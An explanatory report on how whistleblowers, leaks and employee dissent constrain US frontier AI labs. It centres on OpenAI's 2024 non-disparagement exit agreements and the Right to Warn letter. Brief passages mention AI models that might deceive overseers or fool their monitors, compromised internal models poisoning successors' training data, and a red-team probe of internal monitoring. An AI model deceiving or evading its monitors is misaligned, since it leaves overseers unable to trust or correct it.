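# Whistleblowers, Journalists and Employee Dissent as Checks on US AI Labs

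## What whistleblowing, leaks and staff dissent are, and how they could restrain an AI company

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what the public knows about safety inside these companies comes from their employees. Some report problems to a manager or regulator, some talk to reporters, and some resign and publish their reasons. Congress has passed no law written for people who warn about AI risks, so most of this happens through informal channels. It is unclear how much those channels change what the companies do.

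The subject drew wide attention in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing a company even on the basis of public facts (Bullock and Arnold, Institute for Law & AI, 2025). Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or similar units they had already earned. A few weeks later, a group of current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks.

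### Kinds of disclosure and who receives them

The most common scholarly definition of whistleblowing comes from the management researchers Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). It covers any disclosure by a current or former member of an organisation about "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control, made to someone who may be able to act. This includes both emails to a company's own safety committee and testimony to Congress. One narrower definition, recorded in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires the release of non-public information outside normal channels, as a moral protest. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses "internal reporting" for disclosures within the organisation and "external whistle blowing" for disclosures to the press or a government agency.

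The broad sense of "whistleblower" suits AI companies better. It covers any insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, whether inside the company, in government or in public. The definition includes danger because much of what worries AI staff breaks no law. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections centre on illegal activity.

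Leaking means passing on confidential information without the company's permission, usually to a journalist who promises anonymity. Some leaks are also whistleblowing, but others are not, such as when an employee reveals a launch date out of vanity. Leaking may now be the most common form of disclosure. *Anonymous Sources*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, describes 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. That one year of anonymous cases outnumbered all the named cases AIWI had documented across nearly a decade. AIWI chose which cases to track, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

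In a public resignation, an employee leaves and publicly explains why. The statement is aimed at the general public, but former colleagues and potential recruits read it too, and the company may care more about their reactions. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. Collective protest covers open letters, petitions and walkouts. Organisers normally address management or the board first, but often publish the text so that customers and legislators see it too.

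### What insiders can see

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders need an invitation to test an unreleased one, and unreleased models increasingly do important work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes models that developers use internally to write research code, generate training data and evaluate other models. A flawed or compromised model used this way could skew safety research or poison the training data of its successors. The paper finds that external oversight of these uses is limited. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies which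 facts about internal deployment a company must disclose or make public.

The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommend are a fair list of what outsiders don't know. They include how long models run without human direction, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. An engineer on the right team learns these things through ordinary work. Staff may also know whether a test result arrived before or after the launch decision, which a published model report need not include.

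AI companies allow outsiders some access. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But the company sets the terms of such visits and decides what they cover.

The gap between internal and public models may widen. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among models that appear to have been used internally before release. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Some participants named insiders who leak milestones as one of the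 pressures against keeping models internal.

One such leak came on 24 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerous gap opening between what the models can do and what people can control. Some of them also said executives were out of touch with the size of the risk, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). Outsiders could not have written the Axios story from public material and cannot easily check it.

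The legal paper *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing deserves most attention where trade secrecy and copyright keep information from outsiders, because detecting problems then depends on people who already have that information. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that disclosures can expose trade secrets or information that someone could use to compromise security, and recommends clear procedures for reporting safely.

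### From a disclosure to a change in conduct

A disclosure can restrain a company only if someone notices a problem and tells somebody who believes them. Customers, staff, investors, courts or lawmakers must then respond in a way that hurts the company more than changing would.

Whistleblowers rarely report only once. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Half of the first reports stayed inside the organisation, but at least 83% of the final ones went outside. The employer or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases (the range reflects missing data), and careers suffered in 43–57%. In at least 40%, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Because the sample is small and the cases are famous, these percentages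 are weak evidence of how often an ordinary complaint ends badly. The shift from internal to external reporting is better supported, since a British study of whistleblowers also found it.

It is harder to get people to believe a warning about AI than a report of, say, fraud, which leaves records such as invoices. A warning that a future model will deceive its overseers is partly a forecast, and the company holds most of the evidence. Documents make a warning more credible, as do several sources who agree. Visible sacrifice also helps, because people seldom give up a fortune to say something they think is false. Even an agency set up to receive tips has to discard much of what it gets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, though these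 figures don't give a success rate because awards often follow tips from earlier years.

Finally, the response has to hurt the company. Customers can cancel contracts, and investors can insist on a lower valuation. Staff can leave or refuse work. Courts can award damages, and lawmakers can pass a law in response. A story that leads only to two days of angry posts does the company almost no harm.

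### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how discontented people discipline an organisation. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). When people leave, management sees the loss but isn't told the reason, whereas complaints explain the problem but take time and effort. Hirschman worried that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first and would have complained loudest had they stayed. Loyalty delays their exit, and a believable threat to leave gives complaints more force.

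Frontier AI staff are highly paid, and rival companies hire them readily. Hirschman's account most simply predicts that many will leave, the most worried first, and that internal criticism will weaken. But easy exit also makes the threat to leave credible, and a company that cannot easily replace a researcher has reason to listen. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* expresses this second mechanism in game theory. In the model, exit causes a loss, leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy, and voice gives members a share of the gains from avoiding it. How strong the effect is at an AI company depends on who threatens to leave, since management may make concessions to keep someone who is essential to a training run but let someone who wants to delay it go.

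Criticizing an AI company publicly after leaving is also riskier than leaving quietly. A departing researcher can find another job at similar pay, but a public attack on the old employer may put their equity at risk and worry the next employer. Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is tight-knit, which makes the social consequences of speaking out worse. We should therefore expect many researchers to leave quietly and few to speak out, even among those with the same concerns. But high pay can also make speaking out easier, since someone who has already sold shares can afford a long spell without work.

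Hirschman later revised part of the theory. He had assumed that voice takes effort and sacrifice, while exit generally takes neither. After the American protests of 1970, which followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, he concluded that this was true only in normal times. People sometimes protest because they want to, whatever the sacrifice. A model that assumes AI employees only maximize their own wealth will leave out those cases.

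### The arithmetic of deterrence

Calculation still shows where the pressure is weak. Every number in this example is illustrative. Suppose a company can gain $100 million by cutting a safety test short and launching six weeks early. If the shortcut comes out and people react, it will lose $300 million in cancelled contracts, departures and legal bills. Say there is an 80% chance that an employee notices, a 25% chance that the employee tells someone outside, and a 50% chance that the recipient believes it and sets off the reaction. Then

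0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.10, and 0.10 × $300 million = $30 million.

The expected cost is well below the gain, so a company that cares only about money launches early. Doubling the chance that the employee speaks, perhaps through better legal protection, raises the expected cost to $60 million, which is still less than the gain. If better evidence also raises the chance of belief from 50% to 90%, the expected cost reaches $108 million and launching early is no longer profitable. Raising the cost of exposure above $1 billion could have the same effect, even if the chance of exposure stayed at 10%. Beri and Baker likewise call on lawmakers to set sanctions that offset the expected gain from a violation, which they expect to be unusually large in AI. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of deterrence in other industries.

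The company's calculation changes after the launch. It has already gained its six weeks, and now looks only for the cheapest way to stop the losses. If an apology or a rewritten policy will calm everyone down, it has little reason to do more.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employee who speaks out has a 50% chance of losing $2 million of equity, an expected loss of $1 million. The employee sees a 5% chance that speaking out will change the decision. Speaking out is then worthwhile only for someone who values the change at more than $20 million. Reliable anonymity that cuts the chance of loss to 10% lowers the threshold to $4 million. A reward would also help. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanction their tip leads to, but such a scheme pays nothing when the danger is lawful, because there is no sanction to share. The equity figure is realistic. AIWI's *Right to Warn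 & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, risked nearly $2 million by declining to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

Few people would speak on those terms, but only one needs to. If 50 employees know about the shortcut and each has an independent 2% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only five know, it is under 10%. Companies can therefore make disclosure less likely by restricting access to information, and they may have security reasons for doing so anyway. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that employees decide independently. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a launch or a rise in the company's market value can act as a collective reward, giving colleagues a shared reason to censor themselves.

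### Five response levels

Cases differ too much for "it had an impact" to be a useful description, so disclosures are classified on the scale below by the strongest result that followed.

| Response level | What an outsider would find |
|---|---|
| 0. None | No visible reaction from the company or the authorities |
| 1. Statement | A denial, an apology or a promise |
| 2. Changed written policy | New or amended contract terms, rules or published commitments |
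| 3. Changed conduct | A difference in what the company does that outsiders can check, such as a delayed launch or a released test report |
| 4. Binding rule or penalty | A statute, court order, fine or enforceable settlement |

The levels rank results by how hard they are to fake or withdraw, not by how much good they do, so a small fine ranks above a large voluntary improvement in testing. A promise stays at level 1 until the company changes a document or its behaviour. The Axios story of November 2026 was at level 1 two days after publication, judging by Novara Media's account, in which an Anthropic spokesperson replied that holding a model back from release while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

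### What the public record leaves out

A level records what followed a disclosure, which the company might have done anyway. AIWI reviewed six cases with named whistleblowers and found that each whistleblower tried internal channels first and then went outside, after which something changed at the company. In one case, though, the product stayed on the market and the change was an update to certain safety features, which technology companies make all the time. It is easier to believe that a disclosure caused a change when the change addresses the specific complaint, comes quickly, has a downside for the company and was not also made by rivals that faced no exposure. An admission by the company is further evidence, though companies have reasons to deny that they gave way to pressure.

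The other difficulty is that much dissent, and much of its effect, never becomes public. If a manager fixes a problem within days of an employee raising it, no reporter will write about it. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) describes how some policymakers came to favour internal reporting during the 1990s, so that organisations could remedy malpractice without a public scandal. The public also doesn't see the shortcuts that executives avoid for fear of a leak, or the concerns that employees keep to themselves. Beri and Baker acknowledge the resulting bias in their own sample, which contains only successful reports because failed and unmade ones seldom become public.

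These gaps distort the public record in opposite directions. A company's employees might have 100 serious concerns, keep 60 to themselves, raise 30 internally and take 10 to the press. If the company changes course after 6 of those 10, the public record shows a success rate of 60%. If managers also quietly fixed all 30 of the concerns raised internally, speaking up worked for 36 of the 100. If they ignored all 30, it worked for 6. Press coverage would be the same in both cases.

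## OpenAI's exit agreements and what their exposure changed

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case of a leak changing an AI company's policy, because the contracts became public and the company reversed itself within a week. Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on Friday 17 May 2024. Two leading safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned from OpenAI earlier that week, and for several days Leike's only public explanation was "I resigned". The exit agreements gave former staff a strong reason to say little.

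### How the exit papers worked

People leaving OpenAI received a general release, which is normally a waiver in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue the employer, often in return for severance pay. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that OpenAI's version also banned criticism of the company for the rest of the signer's life, and that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces clauses in which signers promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and accepted unlimited liability for any damages OpenAI might suffer from a breach.

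Departing employees who signed the exit agreement kept their vested equity, which often made up most of an OpenAI employee's pay. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of it.

OpenAI also threatened to stop former employees from selling their equity. Because the company is private, its staff cannot sell their units on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets holders sell. Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May from hundreds of pages of leaked documents, describes a former employee who refused the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancellation and warned that people who didn't sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. Someone excluded in this way might own millions of dollars of equity and be unable to sell any of it, while the company could truthfully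 say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the underlying corporate documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Mowshowitz (2024) found in *OpenAI Fallout* that the company extended the deadline for people who pushed back, but that most people signed.

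Someone who drafts employment agreements for a living, and who initially defended OpenAI, told Mowshowitz that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause. But this person called the seven-day deadline highly unusual and said 21 days was more typical. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

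The arrangement stayed secret for years. An internal message from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dated the equity provision to 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* traces the lifelong agreements back to at least 2017 and estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of going public, the chance that all of them would stay silent is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. So either the true chance per person was far below 1%, or the decisions weren't independent. Both are plausible, because everyone faced the same penalty and signers, who couldn't mention the agreement, couldn't easily find out who else objected. Most current staff didn't know they would be asked to sign when they left.

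### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He declined to sign the exit agreement, putting at risk nearly $2 million, which he estimated was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be free to criticize the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

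Piper's first report says Kokotajlo gave up the money. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which implies that he still had it. Either way, he expected to lose it when he refused to sign. He may not have been the only one to refuse, since *Non-Disparagement Canaries* lists three other former employees who were not bound, either because they didn't sign or because OpenAI never offered them the agreement. But Kokotajlo publicly confirmed that refusing could mean losing vested equity, which gave Piper a named source in addition to the documents and anonymous sources.

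### What Altman knew

On Saturday 18 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so when people refused to sign an exit agreement. He added that the provision should never have been in any document and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon took the blame for the delay, telling staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier.

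Four days later Vox published documents that made this hard to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's employee equity on 10 April 2023. Under those papers, former employees who didn't sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units. The company could also cut a dismissed employee's units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and could choose who took part in tender offers. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president for personnel, had signed a separation letter setting out the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. When Vox asked how the clauses got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not explain.

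Chief executives sign many long documents, and a signature doesn't prove that they read them. Mowshowitz counters that lawyers don't add such an unusual clause to corporate papers without consulting anyone. Mowshowitz also cites an OpenAI account that dates the discovery of the problem to February 2024, while Kwon's message suggests mid-April. Either way, someone had noticed it before 29 April, when Lightcap signed another set of exit papers with similar terms.

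The accusation reached a court in April 2025, when a group of former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration is only one side's evidence. The documents prove that Altman approved the power to take equity back, but they don't show whether he knew how his staff were using it.

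### The reversal of May 2024

Within hours of the original story, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a new policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Altman apologized the next day, admitting that the provision existed and promising to change the wording, but he did not release anyone who had already signed.

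That came only with the second story. On 22 May, the day it appeared, Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones.

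OpenAI sent the messages to former employees on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the central promise that, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement, OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". The company also said it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms, the latter of which restrict former staff from recruiting their old colleagues. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee.

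| What OpenAI could use against former staff | Position after 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Lifelong ban on criticism | OpenAI dropped it from standard papers and promised to release former staff, except under mutual agreements |
| Ban on revealing the agreement | Some messages waived the whole agreement, others only parts of it |
| Cancellation of vested equity | OpenAI promised never to do this |
| Exclusion from tender offers | OpenAI gave no firm promise, but a spokesperson expected former staff to stay eligible |
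| Confidentiality of internal information | No change |

Critics worried most about the fourth row. Mowshowitz argued that as long as OpenAI decides who may sell, former employees with unsold equity have a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI also claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially set at zero.

The last row may matter more for safety. A former employee who had signed the release commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries* that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable factual criticism. In their experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover almost anything a person observes inside the company, did more to hold people back. So did the company's informal power, for example to stop collaborating on research or to make life harder for a critic's friends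 who still work there. The reversal left both in place and mainly freed former staff to give opinions based on public facts.

### Whether OpenAI released everyone

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of former employees, but the company published no list. Outsiders couldn't find out by asking, because people who were still bound couldn't say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* initially counted only five people who had publicly reported their release. The post raised particular concern about former OpenAI staff who now worked on AI policy or tested AI models for safety, including some at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes. It invited everyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable.

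Piper replied in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was "quite confident" the company had retracted the contract widely. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the reversal later told her that OpenAI had released them from it, as did many others. The first group had nothing obvious in common that would have let the company single them out. The only people she knew of who had signed after 2019 and received no message were those with mutual agreements, including Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI to found it. People who signed before 2019 didn't reliably hear from the company, but those she knew of were released when they emailed HR.

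One commenter's story helps explain why so few had spoken up. The commenter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a message that lifted the ban on criticism but did not mention the ban on revealing the agreement, so announcing the release would have broken the contract. The commenter asked OpenAI for permission to talk about it, and OpenAI agreed.

Piper's evidence is better than the count of public statements, because most people have no reason to make one, and anyone OpenAI had left out could have contacted her anonymously. The legal doubt is harder to dismiss. Some messages said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and one signer pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, concluded that the promise was not binding. A court might still hold OpenAI to a written promise that people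 had relied on. Suing a former employee for reasonable criticism would now be a public relations disaster, which probably protects people better than the wording of the messages does.

### The SEC complaint and the senators' letters

One or more anonymous whistleblowers hired the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), which filed a formal complaint with the SEC. On 1 July 2024, the firm followed up with a letter urging the agency's chair to investigate quickly (Kohn 2024, *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*). The Washington Post published the letter on 13 July after getting it from a source in Congress.

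The earlier stories had been about restrictions on speaking publicly, but the complaint was about restrictions on speaking to the government. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged breaches. The non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint also alleges that the agreements kept these unlawful terms secret and made employees give up the financial awards Congress created for whistleblowers.

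The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell all past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. They wanted a penalty as a warning to other AI companies, even if OpenAI was already fixing its contracts. OpenAI responded that it had made "important changes" to its departure process.

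Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, has campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade. His staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, asking for a reply by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, whether the company had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. The question about employee requests was the most useful, because the answer would have shown whether the consent requirement had ever stopped anybody.

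OpenAI publicly answered part of the first question the same day. According to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a spokesperson said the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and updated its documents. Altman made a similar statement on X. Grassley's office said OpenAI had not yet handed over the agreements the office had requested.

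Five other senators, led by the Democrat Brian Schatz, had also written to OpenAI in July. They had noticed the tender-offer problem and asked the company to commit to dropping any other provision it could use to penalize critics, including the power to stop them from selling equity. Kwon replied on 31 July that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases, NDTV reported. On the power to block sales, he only repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so.

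There is no public sign that the SEC has penalized OpenAI over the agreements. The agency generally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public penalty doesn't show that it ignored the complaint. Grassley later sponsored a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and his office cites the letter to Altman as background in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

### Anthropic's agreements

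Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024 a LessWrong user, citing private information, wrote that the company had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticize it and never to mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

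This case is milder because severance is an extra payment, usually for people the company has dismissed or laid off, so someone who refuses to sign keeps everything already earned. But the secrecy was similar, and Anthropic was slow to admit it. McCandlish at first said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee who had left in 2022 replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then wrote that the company was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic released that former employee from the agreement completely. For everyone else, it remained unclear whether the promise covered criticism unrelated to safety. The number of people who signed is unknown, and at least one person who left in 2023 was never offered such an agreement.

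Anthropic began removing the terms 15 days after the first Vox story, and told the public only when someone raised the matter. The timing suggests that OpenAI's exposure prompted the change, although Anthropic did not give that as its reason.

### How far the exposure worked, and why

OpenAI changed its written policy, which is a level 2 result. Press coverage almost certainly caused the change. The company had used the terms for about five years and was still using them in late April. It dropped them six days after the first story, and each of its concessions followed a new article. OpenAI's claim that it was already fixing the problem may be true, but there is no evidence that it would have contacted hundreds of former employees without the publicity.

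OpenAI's release of former staff is level 2 because it changed their contracts. There is a case for level 3, changed conduct, since reporters saw the messages and former staff confirmed their release. But the conduct that would matter is how OpenAI treats its critics when they want to sell their shares, and outsiders can't see that. Anthropic's response was also level 2. Judged separately, the SEC complaint and Grassley's letter are level 1, because the only results anyone can verify are statements from the company.

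Few safety concerns will be as easy to prove and explain as this one was. The evidence consisted of signed documents, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss the story as the opinion of a disgruntled employee, and Altman's denial lost credibility when Vox published his signature. Most readers could also see, without technical knowledge, that an employer shouldn't take back pay someone has already earned, whereas a dispute over whether a week is long enough to test a model quickly becomes an argument between experts.

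The exit agreements also threatened people OpenAI still needed, because every current employee with equity would face the same terms on leaving. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. Even staff who care little about safety care about their own shares, whereas a complaint about harm to the public doesn't give colleagues the same personal reason to join in.

Above all, OpenAI gave up little by backing down. It said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, so promising not to do so cost it no money. It lost some control over what former staff said but kept control over when they could sell their equity. It didn't have to delay a model, repeat a safety test or give up any revenue.

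## The right to warn letter and the reporting policies companies have adopted since

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI began releasing former staff from its ban on criticism, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. The leading computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

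Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, and the other four all worked at OpenAI. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because OpenAI had just promised former employees that it would not take their equity, while current employees could still lose their jobs.

Whistleblower law gave the signatories little protection because it focused on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. An employee who thinks a company tested a model too little before release usually can't point to a statute, as someone reporting fraud can, because no statute says how much testing is enough. Confidentiality agreements also barred staff from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The companies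 had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments, and none to share it with anyone else.

### Four demands and the trade-secret objection

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No gag clauses: the company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish critics through their vested equity.
2. An anonymous channel: current and former staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, through a process whose anonymity they can verify.
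3. Open criticism: staff can also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Last-resort disclosure: the company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand, to allow public disclosure as a last resort, is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories softened it by agreeing that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel once one exists, but they wanted staff to remain free to go public until then. A company could therefore make the fourth demand much less threatening by meeting the second, which calls for such a channel.

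The main objection to whistleblower protections is that they put trade secrets at risk. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), though otherwise sympathetic, acknowledged that executives have reason to fear staff will release secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied on these grounds against laws containing whistleblower protections.

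The letter only partly addresses this objection. It protects trade secrets when employees criticise a company openly, but its provision for last-resort disclosure covers confidential information about risks, and some of that information is also a trade secret. For example, a test showing that a new training method makes models deceptive may also reveal the method. The signatories also didn't specify who decides that the other processes have failed. Leaving the decision to employees would let anyone who loses an internal argument about safety claim the right to publish, while leaving it to the company would make the protection worth very little. An independent expert organisation could decide instead, which is a good reason to take seriously the part of the second demand that involves one. The objection is much weaker against reports to a regulator, because a regulator can keep the information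 confidential.

### OpenAI's policy and its revision

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline when the letter appeared, but the signatories evidently didn't think it was enough. OpenAI (2026) dates this "Integrity Line" to April 2024 in its statement *OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy*.

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

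| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, agents, interns and anyone else providing services; an appendix adds former staff and others in the EU |
| On what | Breaches of law or company policy, including AI safety rules | The same, plus any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| To whom | Manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | The same, plus Compliance, which now runs the line, and security investigators |
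| Anonymity | The line accepts anonymous reports, and staff may not try to identify the sender | OpenAI has no access to identifying metadata and can exchange messages with an anonymous sender |
| Who investigates | Unnamed "dedicated functions", with some cases going to the board's audit committee | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns |
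| Deadlines | None | For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports in two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days |
| Reports to government | Staff may report to agencies that enforce the law | Staff may also go to Congress, and need not tell OpenAI first |
| Disclosure to the press | No protection; leaks are on the list of things to report | No general protection; media leaks count as misconduct, with a limited exception in the EU |

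The most important change is the new category of "AI Safety Concerns". The 2024 policy sent complaints about launches and other business decisions back to the teams responsible. An employee can now ask Compliance to look at gaps in testing, weak safeguards or a dangerous new capability, without alleging that anyone broke a rule. This addresses the complaint that whistleblower protections cover only illegal activity.

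But OpenAI handles these concerns less rigorously than it handles misconduct. Its deadlines appear only in the section on misconduct, and it says the safety review is not "a formal investigation in nature". The review is meant to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. Compliance may pass the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It may also conclude that the appropriate people have already considered it.

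Suppose a researcher thinks a model is too dangerous to launch. If the executives haven't seen the worrying test result, reporting it internally could work well. If they have seen it and want to launch anyway, the researcher may learn only that the right people made the decision. This is understandable, since no company is likely to let its compliance team overrule every launch. But the letter's signatories were at least as worried about leaders who know about a risk and accept it.

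OpenAI has barely changed its position on disclosures to the press. In the EU, its policy follows European law, under which a public disclosure may be protected if earlier reports led nowhere, the danger is imminent or manifest, or going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. OpenAI gives employees in San Francisco no such assurance. It says in its statement that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, citing the technology's importance to national security.

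### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covered only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how the policy worked at first. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators also seemed able to use it. People could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial hotline service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own conduct.

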